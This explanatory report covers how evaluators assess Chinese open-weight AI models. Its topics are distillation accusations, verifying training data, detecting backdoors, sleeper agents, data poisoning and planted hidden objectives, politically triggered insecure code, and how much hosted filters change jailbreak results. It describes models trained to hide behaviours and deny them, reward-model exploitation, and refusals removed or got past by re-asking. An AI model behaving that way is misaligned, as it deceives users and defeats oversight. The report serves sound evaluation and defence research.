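Evaluators who cannot recover the training data have to rely on what the developer publishes. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores the company's disclosures about R1 and the V3 base model it was built on. The report is part of the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. DeepSeek earned the point on five of the 20 indicators about data.

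| Subject of the indicators | Points | Assessors' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of acquiring data | 0 of 1 | DeepSeek names web pages and e-books, but not whether it crawled them or took existing datasets |
| Public datasets, licensed data and payment, new human-made data, instructions to workers, labour conditions | 0 of 6 | No information |
| Name of web crawler and how sites can opt out | 0 of 1 | DeepSeek does not name its crawler |
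| Use of customers' data, and notice to customers | 0 of 2 | The privacy policy lists what DeepSeek collects, not which sources it trains on |
| Sources and purpose of synthetic data | 2 of 2 | Papers explain how DeepSeek's own models generated examples, and why |
| Methods and purpose of processing | 2 of 2 | DeepSeek describes its filters in general terms |
| Techniques used in processing | 0 of 1 | No account of how the filters work |
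| Total size | 1 of 1 | The papers give enough figures for an estimate |
| Languages and subject areas | 0 of 2 | No proportions for the pre-training data |
| Outside access to the data, and replicability | 0 of 2 | No information |

The points are for disclosure, and nobody outside DeepSeek has checked the disclosures against the data. Some of the disclosures are also too general to help assess risk. DeepSeek lists filters for hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible infringement, but does not mention material on hacking or biological and chemical weapons. It may have removed such material without saying so, or left all of it in.

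The size figures show that a very small share of the training data can have a large effect on how a model reasons. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, then turned it into R1 with about 800,000 fine-tuning examples averaging 5,000 tokens each. Those examples total about four billion tokens, or one part in 3,700 of the pre-training data. American officials' most serious accusations concern this fine-tuning data.

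### Distillation as a test case

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually a more capable one. Developers do it openly with their own models, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that companies also distil other developers' systems in legitimate work. But American companies' terms of use restrict distillation, and by early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused Chinese developers of it, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) recounts.

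The NSA, CISA and FBI make the American government's most detailed case in a joint advisory of 8 September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Billions of tokens would add very little to DeepSeek-V3's pre-training data, but are on the scale of R1's entire fine-tuning set.

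The agencies mostly describe how companies get access to American models: sharing premium subscriptions across teams, sending requests through cloud providers and resellers, switching routes automatically when one is blocked, and using a grey market of relays called "transfer stations". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) adds fraudulent accounts, accounts used from many addresses, and prompts asking a model to explain the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. American developers and their resellers could see all of this in their own records. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the American models and skills that each company allegedly distilled, but provide no logs and cite no analysis of weights.

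Access records can show that a company collected a model's answers, but not that it trained on them. The agencies assert that the companies did so without explaining how they know. They may have intelligence from inside the companies that they can't publish. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have run on its own machines without OpenAI knowing, which suggests a source other than OpenAI's records.

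The DeepSeek list has a more serious problem, because as written it cannot describe how DeepSeek made the original R1. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before Claude 3.7, which is on the list. Two other models on the list, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek released updated versions of R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have merged several models under two names.

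None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Neither ministry addressed whether particular companies had trained on particular outputs.

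In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Those dates do not rule out a late round of training on Fable 5's answers. Two weeks is too short to build a frontier model from nothing, since DeepSeek's pre-training of V3 took nearly two months, but the two reinforcement-learning runs behind R1 took 198 and 80 hours, less than twelve days in total. The comparison is rough because K3 is a much larger model.

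OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). It tied part of a distillation campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

The weights alone are unlikely to show what a model was trained on. A model that calls itself ChatGPT, or writes like it, may have learned to do so from web pages rather than from deliberate training on ChatGPT's answers. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the pages it crawled contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not deliberately include such answers in the last phase of pre-training.

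An American developer could learn more by combining the weights with its own logs. Membership inference is weak on a single text, but a developer that has logged thousands of suspicious exchanges can pool them. Suppose training on an answer lowers its loss by only a tenth of the standard deviation between answers. A test on one pair of answers would then be right about 53% of the time. With 10,000 logged answers and 10,000 comparable answers that the suspect never received, the standard error of the difference would fall to 0.014 standard deviations, and the same effect would be seven standard errors from zero. The comparison answers would have to match the logged ones closely in subject, style and date. Duan and colleagues found that apparent successes in membership inference often came from a mismatch of this kind.

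The agencies also advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. This is meant to make the stolen data less useful, but a distinctive alteration could also serve as a marker. If it later appeared in a Chinese model's published weights, that would be good evidence that the model was trained on the altered answers, and any outside laboratory could check it.

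### Proving a training history

A developer could try to answer such accusations by proving what it trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes one approach. The developer gives a verifier its data in order, its training code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier reruns selected stretches of the training and checks that they lead from one checkpoint to the next. It can also check that each checkpoint has an unusually low loss on the data the developer says came just before it, since models fit the most recent data best.

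The reruns never match exactly. Computers round after almost every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each addition rounds down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the small discrepancies grow over a long run. The verifier therefore has to accept a near match. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) notes that such checks give only probabilistic assurance and could miss a handful of harmful examples.

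Their company, Gensyn, removed the discrepancies. It wrote a library that performs each sum in a fixed order, treats extremely small numbers the same way on every chip, and calculates each random number from its position in the run. It also fixed the order of the training data in advance, so that the order doesn't depend on the number of machines. Gensyn used this system to train OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, and released it in September 2026 with all its pre-training data, its code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary graphics card or an Apple computer and check that every bit matches the original result.

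Nobody could replay the whole run on one such machine, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to share the work. Full coverage matters because auditors who checked a random 10% of the steps would miss a single falsified step 90% of the time. If 22 steps were falsified, they would still miss all of them about 10% of the time.

Moonshot or DeepSeek would have to adopt this system before training began, accept slower computation, and publish data they now treat as a trade secret. The system would not help with existing models. OPEN-1B's audit also covers only pre-training, whereas much of what distinguishes K3.1 Pro comes from reinforcement learning. K3.1 Pro also has about 1,700 times as many weights as OPEN-1B. A private audit by a trusted third party would protect the data, but Chinese companies and Western governments would have to agree on the auditor. Even a perfect proof would show only which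 texts the developer used, not who wrote them, so an American company would still have to search the data for answers from its own models.

### Where the missing history matters most

An evaluator can measure how much a model helps an attacker without knowing how the model was trained. If K3 can write a working exploit, it is equally dangerous whether Moonshot trained it on Fable 5's answers or its own. According to Axios, Kratsios argued in April that distillation can strip away guardrails, and an evaluator can check whether a model has them by testing its refusals directly.

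Uncertainty about the training data affects forecasts much more. If Moonshot depends on American models' answers, K3's scores overstate what the company could achieve without them, and better protection of those models would slow it down. Otherwise, such protection will achieve little. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, but neither counts of exchanges nor the published weights can establish how much it contributes. Measuring that well would require a comparison with a model trained without the disputed data, and only Moonshot is in a position to make one.

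Not knowing the training data weakens reassuring conclusions the most. If a model seems to know little about making pathogens, an evaluator cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or would reveal it with a better prompt, and in the second case will underestimate the risk. Evaluators can also miss sabotage, because a few poisoned documents among trillions of tokens could give a model a hidden behaviour. No existing method can recover the full training data, so evaluators have to look for the behaviour itself.

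## Searching the weights for hidden behaviour

A hidden behaviour is one that ordinary tests do not reveal. The best-studied kind is a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does something different, such as writing insecure code. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built experimental backdoored models, now known as "sleeper agents". According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), several forms of safety training failed to remove the backdoors.

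Someone who downloads a Chinese model might reasonably ask whether it contains a similar hidden behaviour. An evaluator with the weights can sometimes find one, but nobody has a way to show that a large language model has none.

### Why passing a test proves little

There are far too many possible triggers for an evaluator to try them all. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows eight million billion phrases of three tokens. An evaluator who could test a billion phrases a second would need about three months to get through those, and ten billion years for phrases of five tokens. A trigger could also be a topic, a date or the user's apparent employer.

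Random sampling can miss rare bad behaviour. If an evaluator sends n randomly chosen prompts and sees no bad behaviour, the true rate on prompts of that kind is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Thirty thousand clean answers would put the rate below one in 10,000, but a service that answers ten million similar requests a day could still give up to a thousand bad answers daily. Sampling also can't reveal behaviour that depends on a trigger the evaluator's prompts never contain.

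### How little poisoned data it takes

A backdoor can get into a model without the developer's knowledge. Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, where outsiders can plant documents, a practice called data poisoning. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest.

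The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Nobody has tested whether 250 documents would be enough for GLM-5, but if they were, they would make up about one in every 68 million of its training tokens.

Gibberish is harmless and easy to measure, and a subtler behaviour might take more poisoned documents to teach. Later training may also weaken a backdoor. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly reduced the effect. But when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and their share of the data hardly mattered.

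Trusting the developer is not enough, because Moonshot or Z.ai could release a poisoned model without knowing it. For the same reason, an evaluator who found a backdoor in K3.1 Pro could not tell from the weights alone who had put it there.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Some hidden behaviours have no trigger phrase. A model may have learned an objective its developer did not intend, and show it only in some situations. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find such an objective. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had only an API, did not.

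The successful teams used several methods, including examining the model's internals and searching its training data. Anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro gets the weights without the training data, and no team in the exercise worked under that condition. The exercise suggests that full access helps a great deal, but we can't tell from it how much of the benefit came from the weights.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what auditors can find without the training data. The researchers made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

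The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the most useful extra tool. That tool wrote many text fragments and had the model continue them outside the usual chat format. Anyone with the weights can do this, but a developer's API may not allow it.

Tools for examining the models' internals helped less. On one of the easier types of model, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models given the stronger of two kinds of training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them, partly because it followed false leads from noisy results. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on the hardest type of model.

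The right tool could still make a large difference. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and to behave normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by talking to the models. Another tool had the models write the user's side of a conversation, and they invented users who worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had been trained.

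An evaluator of GLM-5.2 has a harder task than the agent did, because the agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour and never had to decide whether one was clean. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by brief fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that develop over full training. But Haiku 4.5 is small and no longer recent, so a current agent would probably do better.

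### Scanning for triggers

Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for trigger phrases in open-weight models. Models tend to memorise the examples that gave them a backdoor, so the scanner prompts the model with the markers of its chat format, which often makes it reproduce some of those examples. Barbero, Gu and colleagues recovered post-training data in much the same way. The scanner then picks out suspicious strings from the output and tests them. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its answer much more predictable. Fragments of the trigger often activate the backdoor too, so the scanner does not have to find the exact phrase.

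According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response (87.8%), with no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still produce no false alarms on 13 of them about one time in 18.

The largest model Microsoft tested had 14 billion weights, and K3.1 Pro has 200 times as many. Microsoft also acknowledges that the scanner has more trouble with backdoors whose output varies, such as those that produce insecure code, and that it may miss some kinds of backdoor.

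Microsoft's method may miss triggers based on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responds to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. Researchers drew 512 samples of text from the model without giving it a topic, to see whether the backdoor would surface in them, as Microsoft's method requires. Only one sample related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

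Scanners can do very well on triggers of the kind their designers expected. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American intelligence research programme, covers tests on 125 language models. About half had backdoors, with random sentences as the triggers and responses. A scanner called BAIT, developed during an earlier round of the programme, scored perfectly in a later round without adjustment.

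Another method looks for backdoors without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the changes that fine-tuning made to a suspect model's weights with the changes it made to clean models' weights. The method flagged every backdoor in the study, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller adjustments at each step. Correcting for the size of the changes removed both false alarms.

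This would be hard to apply to K3.1 Pro. An evaluator could subtract K3's weights from K3.1 Pro's to isolate the changes, but would have no clean model trained with the same reinforcement learning to compare those changes with. The subtraction would also cancel out any backdoor already in K3.

Searching with prompts alone is much less effective. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts, in the hope of producing the trigger by chance. Across six models with backdoors, the method found the backdoor in 2.16% of rounds. On clean models, it gave a false alarm in 0.17% of rounds. At those average rates, 200 rounds would give a 99% chance of finding a backdoor and a 29% chance of wrongly flagging a clean model. But results varied widely between models. The method never found the backdoor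 in Google's Gemma 3 in 200 rounds, and both false alarms came from the same model.

### A limit from cryptography

Scanners will probably improve, but they have a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a dishonest trainer could give any model a backdoor that nobody could find just by sending it inputs, even with the original model for comparison. They also proved that, for some simple networks, no efficient test could detect the backdoor even if the tester had all the weights and the training data.

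"Efficient" means the test finishes in a feasible time. Like much of modern cryptography, the proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in that time. The result about weights also assumes that the trainer can tamper with the random numbers used in training. It applies only to networks built on a layer of random weights, which are far simpler than language models.

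So nobody has proved that a backdoor in K3.1 Pro could be this well hidden. But the theorem does mean that no efficient scanner can work on every network. It also means that checking the training data would not always show whether a network has a backdoor, because a dishonest trainer could insert one without changing the data. An auditor would also have to check the random numbers, which a system like OPEN-1B's makes easier.

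### How much reassurance a clean search gives

The value of a clean search depends on how likely the search was to find something. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an evaluator puts the chance that a model has a dangerous hidden behaviour at 5%. The evaluator runs a search that never gives false alarms, and finds nothing. The remaining probability is

P = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

where p is the initial probability and s is the share of hidden behaviours that the search would catch. If the search would catch 20% of cases, the probability falls from 5% to 4.0%. If it would catch 75%, the probability falls to 1.3%.

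| Initial probability | After a clean search that would catch 20% | That would catch 75% | That would catch 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

It is hard to estimate what share of hidden behaviours a search would catch. Microsoft's scanner found 87.8% of fixed-response backdoors in small models. If a quarter of plausible hidden behaviours were of that type and the scanner missed all the others, it would catch about 22% overall. Running it again would add little, because it would mostly miss the same cases. A different kind of search would add more. But to lower the probability of a hidden behaviour from 5% to 0.1%, an evaluator would need searches that together catch 98% of cases, and none of the experiments above supports that figure for a model as large as K3.

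A positive result is also hard to interpret if the search gives false alarms. Suppose it catches 75% of hidden behaviours but also flags 5% of clean models. With the same 5% initial probability that a model has a hidden behaviour, only 44% of flagged models would have one. However, an alarm is easier to resolve than a clean result because, if the search suggests a trigger, the evaluator can test it.

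### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

Evaluators have also looked for hidden behaviour in Chinese models that companies use. The weights can help reveal political training, for instance. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the internal activity of different models and found a pattern associated with alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Anyone can see this alignment without the weights by asking the models about Tiananmen Square. Political training would be more worrying if it affected unrelated work.

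CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports evidence that DeepSeek's R1 writes less secure code when the prompt contains certain political terms. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested R1 on 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in the instructions, most of which described who the code was for. It ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 runs, and had another language model grade the code. The company used the raw weights so that filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not affect the results.

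R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when its instructions described no particular customer, and in 27.2% when it was told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, though 43% is more accurate. That is about eight more vulnerable answers per hundred.

On its own, this comparison is weak evidence. Each variation produced 250 answers, and if the baseline did too, the difference is about 2.2 standard errors. Among 120 comparisons, chance alone would produce about three differences at least that large in either direction. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) raised the possibility that CrowdStrike had picked its most egregious result. CrowdStrike also says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. A consistent effect across many variations would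 be hard to attribute to chance, but the company does not give the combined figures.

The grading is another possible source of error. The model that graded the code agreed with a human grader on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. But if the grading model was stricter with code for politically controversial groups, it could have produced the effect.

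Even if the effect is real, DeepSeek may not have intended it. CrowdStrike thinks the company probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training, which Chinese law encourages, may have taught the model to associate certain groups with negative traits, and that these associations then affected the code it wrote. Researchers call this kind of spillover "emergent misalignment".

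Training R1 to refuse requests might also have made it write worse code when it came close to refusing but complied. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full solution in its reasoning. Because CrowdStrike had the weights, it could at least establish that the refusals came from the model and not from a filter.

*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the American consultancy Booz Allen, found a related pattern in newer models. It compared the code that five models wrote for a neutral user with the code they wrote for a US government agency. The vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 130% higher for the agency. The scores of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose by only 5% and 20%, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 showed no change, and the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 18%.

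Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, had the lowest vulnerability score, below the American model's. These differences therefore do not fit a simple explanation of Chinese models sabotaging American software. Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof that the flaws are intentional, though it recommends banning the models from government work and critical infrastructure. It sells AI evaluation services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

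The samples were also small. Because the models refused so many requests, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, an average of fewer than eight per combination of model and trigger condition, although the company repeated its most important tests up to 15 times. The refusals may also have skewed the comparison, because a model that refuses harder or more sensitive requests leaves a different mix of code to score.

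*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) shows how misleading small samples can be. It compared models' responses to questions that are politically sensitive in China with their responses to similar questions that are not. For Moonshot's Kimi K2, the gap between the two was 88 percentage points with eight questions of each type, but only nine points with 32. For a version of DeepSeek's V3, the gap went from 75 points to minus three. The study concerned refusals, so it does not contradict the findings about code, but it is a good reason to repeat those experiments with more tasks.

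### Finding 5 of the House report

In November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party released *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In Finding 5, the chairmen argue that the risks are growing as the models become more capable, and that "their behavior and security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

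Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the evidence for the finding, some of which concerns Z.ai's newest open-weight model. The American standards institute NIST and an American AI developer assessed that the model can build complete cyber exploits on its own. Testers reduced its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

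This is good evidence that the risks are growing, but it came from testing what the model can do and how easily its refusals can be removed. Ordinary evaluations are meant to test both, so this evidence does not support the claim that they miss anything.

The part of the finding about undetected differences has to rest on other evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the chairmen cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. That closely matches CrowdStrike's description of its study. If the effect is real, Finding 5 is right that a standard programming benchmark would miss it, because the benchmark's tasks do not mention Tibet or Falun Gong.

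But CrowdStrike needed only ordinary prompts and a sensible guess about which words to try. Evaluators can do the same for any model by changing who the prompt says the code is for, with American models as a control. The study is not evidence that anyone planted the behaviour, or that Chinese models contain backdoors that evaluators cannot find. The House report has a classified annex, so the committees may have stronger evidence that outsiders cannot assess.

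## Comparing the download with the developer's hosted service

CrowdStrike tested R1 without DeepSeek's filters, but people who use DeepSeek's app get those filters, along with anything else the company has added or changed. In DeepSeek's own jailbreak tests, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time by itself and 4.3% of the time inside the company's service.

### What a service can add or change

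| What the developer adds or changes | What it does for users | Likely error if an evaluator tests only the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on questions and answers | Block or withdraw some answers | Overestimates harmful answers |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | Changes tone, rules and permitted topics | Either direction |
| Lower numerical precision or a smaller model | May make answers slightly worse | Overestimates capability |
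| Tools such as web search | Let the model do more | Underestimates capability |
| Unannounced updates | Replace the model that users had before | Either direction |
| Account checks and abuse monitoring | Can stop a persistent attacker | Overestimates how easily users can misuse the service |
| Logging | Gives the developer users' data | Misses the privacy risk |
| Censorship required by law | Removes or replaces political answers | Underestimates censorship |

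Account checks and monitoring matter most against people who keep trying after a refusal. V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's hacking tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but UK AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A company that monitors its accounts could notice such attempts and ban the user.

Developers can also change a hosted model without telling anyone. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025).

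Chauvin and colleagues devised a cheap way to detect such changes. They send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so they repeat the request many times and compare the averages with those from another date. They then repeatedly shuffle the results between the two dates to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference. In experiments on models with up to eight billion weights, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

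The researchers also checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. Six hosting companies, which ran 147 of the models, made 36 apparent changes, or slightly more than one per model per year of tracking. The method can't identify the cause of a change, so some may have involved new chips or software rather than new weights.

An evaluator with the weights could use the same method to compare its own copy with the developer's API. A close match would be good evidence that the API runs the published weights without a hidden system prompt, since such a prompt would change the probabilities. A match would not rule out a filter that acts only on certain questions or answers. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because running the same weights on different chips can also cause one. Many services don't return probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 23% of the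 hosted models they could reach on OpenRouter.

Because the weights are public, other companies can also host the model, and they may change it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes a market in which several providers sell the same named model but run it on different infrastructure. *Token Arena* (2026) proposes checking these providers against the developer's own API. The check compares the probabilities that the provider and the API give on 1,024 fixed prompts, converts the difference into a score out of 100, and flags any provider below 95 as running a modified or less precise model. A finding about Moonshot's app therefore may not apply to someone who uses K3 through another company.

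### DeepSeek's tests with and without its filter

The best published comparison of a bare model with the developer's service is in the safety report included in the January 2026 version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek tested R1 and V3 both alone and with what it calls its risk control system.

After each exchange, DeepSeek's software checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the message and the answer to V3 with a prompt that lists eleven safety standards, and V3 identifies any that the answer violates. The service then decides whether to retract the answer.

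A harmful request that contains none of the keywords never reaches the reviewer. The review also happens after the model has answered, so users may be able to read or copy an answer before it disappears.

For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, making 1,120 questions across the two languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers as unsafe, safe or rejected. A safe answer had to address the question and include suitable warnings, while a rejection was a plain refusal by the model or the filter. DeepSeek then repeated the test with jailbreaks drawn at random from a collection of 2,232.

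| Test | Result | R1 alone | R1 with filter | V3 alone | V3 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | Unsafe | 25.2% | 8.5% | 17.6% | 5.3% |
| | Rejected | 5.6% | 27.3% | 8.1% | 25.4% |
| | Safe | 69.2% | 64.2% | 74.3% | 69.3% |
| Questions with jailbreaks | Unsafe | 85.9% | 4.3% | 36.4% | 2.3% |
| | Rejected | 1.9% | 87.3% | 8.9% | 46.5% |
| | Safe | 12.2% | 8.4% | 54.7% | 51.2% |

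DeepSeek published the unsafe and rejected shares, and the safe share is the remainder. An evaluator who tested only R1's weights would have overestimated the service's rate of unsafe answers by a factor of 20 with jailbreaks and a factor of three without them.

The filter worked almost entirely by increasing rejections. Safe answers became slightly less common in all four comparisons, presumably because the filter retracted some of them along with the unsafe ones. All the questions concerned some kind of harm, so the results don't show how often the filter interferes with harmless conversations.

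Oddly, the filtered service gave fewer unsafe answers to questions with jailbreaks than to plain ones. This may be because known jailbreaks are easy to recognise. They often contain stock phrases that a keyword list can catch, and the first of the reviewer's eleven standards is a warning about attempts to manipulate the model. An attacker with a new jailbreak might therefore succeed more often than 4.3% of the time.

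Repeated attempts could also help an attacker. If each new jailbreak had an independent 4.3% chance of working, someone who tried 20 would have a 58% chance of at least one success. The real chance could be much lower, because the failures may be concentrated in a few questions that the filter always misses. Either way, DeepSeek's percentages don't measure how well the service withstands a determined user, which also depends on whether the company notices and bans the account.

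DeepSeek also reports results on public benchmarks, where it counted the filter's refusals as safe answers. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, a service that refused every request would get a safety score of 100%. R1's score rose from 35.0% without the filter to 89.3% with it.

The company's test in 50 languages has a similar problem. It gave five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer. R1 scored 74.2% of the possible points without the filter and 85.9% with it. A service that rejected everything would have scored 80%, more than R1 without the filter.

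HarmBench is also a poor measure of dangerous help in this case. DeepSeek found that R1 did badly on the benchmark's copyright questions, such as requests for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", so part of the 54-point improvement probably comes from blocking song lyrics and similar material rather than blocking help with weapons or hacking.

The score also depends on whether the grader sees the reasoning that R1 writes before its final answer. The unfiltered model scored 58.0% with the reasoning hidden, 23 points higher than with it visible. A service could therefore raise its score by much of that amount just by hiding the reasoning, without making the model any safer. Anyone who runs the weights can read all of the reasoning.

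DeepSeek designed both the filter and most of these tests, so the filter may have done unusually well on them. The models are also old, and we can't infer from the figures how well DeepSeek now protects V4 Pro, or what Z.ai or Moonshot does. The figures are still evidence that a filter can change a safety result by more than 80 percentage points.

Outsiders could check some of this. DeepSeek published the full review prompt, and V3's weights are public, so an evaluator could rebuild the reviewer. The evaluator would not have the keyword list but could send the reviewer every conversation. The conversations it flagged would give a rough upper limit on what the live filter catches, provided DeepSeek still uses the same prompt and model.

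### Comparing bare Chinese models with filtered American ones

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models entirely on its own servers. UK AISI also did not use the developers' services when it tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. These evaluations therefore provide almost no direct evidence about the services that Z.ai and DeepSeek run.

This approach prevented Z.ai from changing the model during the tests or seeing the questions in CAISI's private benchmarks. But CAISI had to rely on indirect evidence even for a basic fact about the service. It based its belief that Z.ai serves the 8-bit version on a listing on OpenRouter.

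CAISI warned that tests through an API might give different results, and judging by DeepSeek's figures, the difference could be large. DeepSeek compared its models with American ones, whose scores reflect the effects of any filters their developers use. With jailbreaks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unsafe answers 26.2% of the time. R1's rate was more than three times Claude's without its filter and about a sixth of Claude's with it. An evaluator could have ranked R1 as far less safe than Claude or far safer, depending on whether it tested R1 with the filter.

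CAISI's safeguard tests were uneven in the same way. It tested the American models with filters, but GLM-5.2, V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 without them. CAISI reasoned that people who host the Chinese models themselves would run them without filters, which makes sense if the question is what an attacker can obtain.

Judging the companies would require different tests. To compare their safety training, CAISI would need to test all the models without filters. It probably could have, since it had already used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters off in its capability tests. To compare how well their customers are protected, it would need to test Z.ai's service with its filters on. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes neither comparison.

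### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights were public

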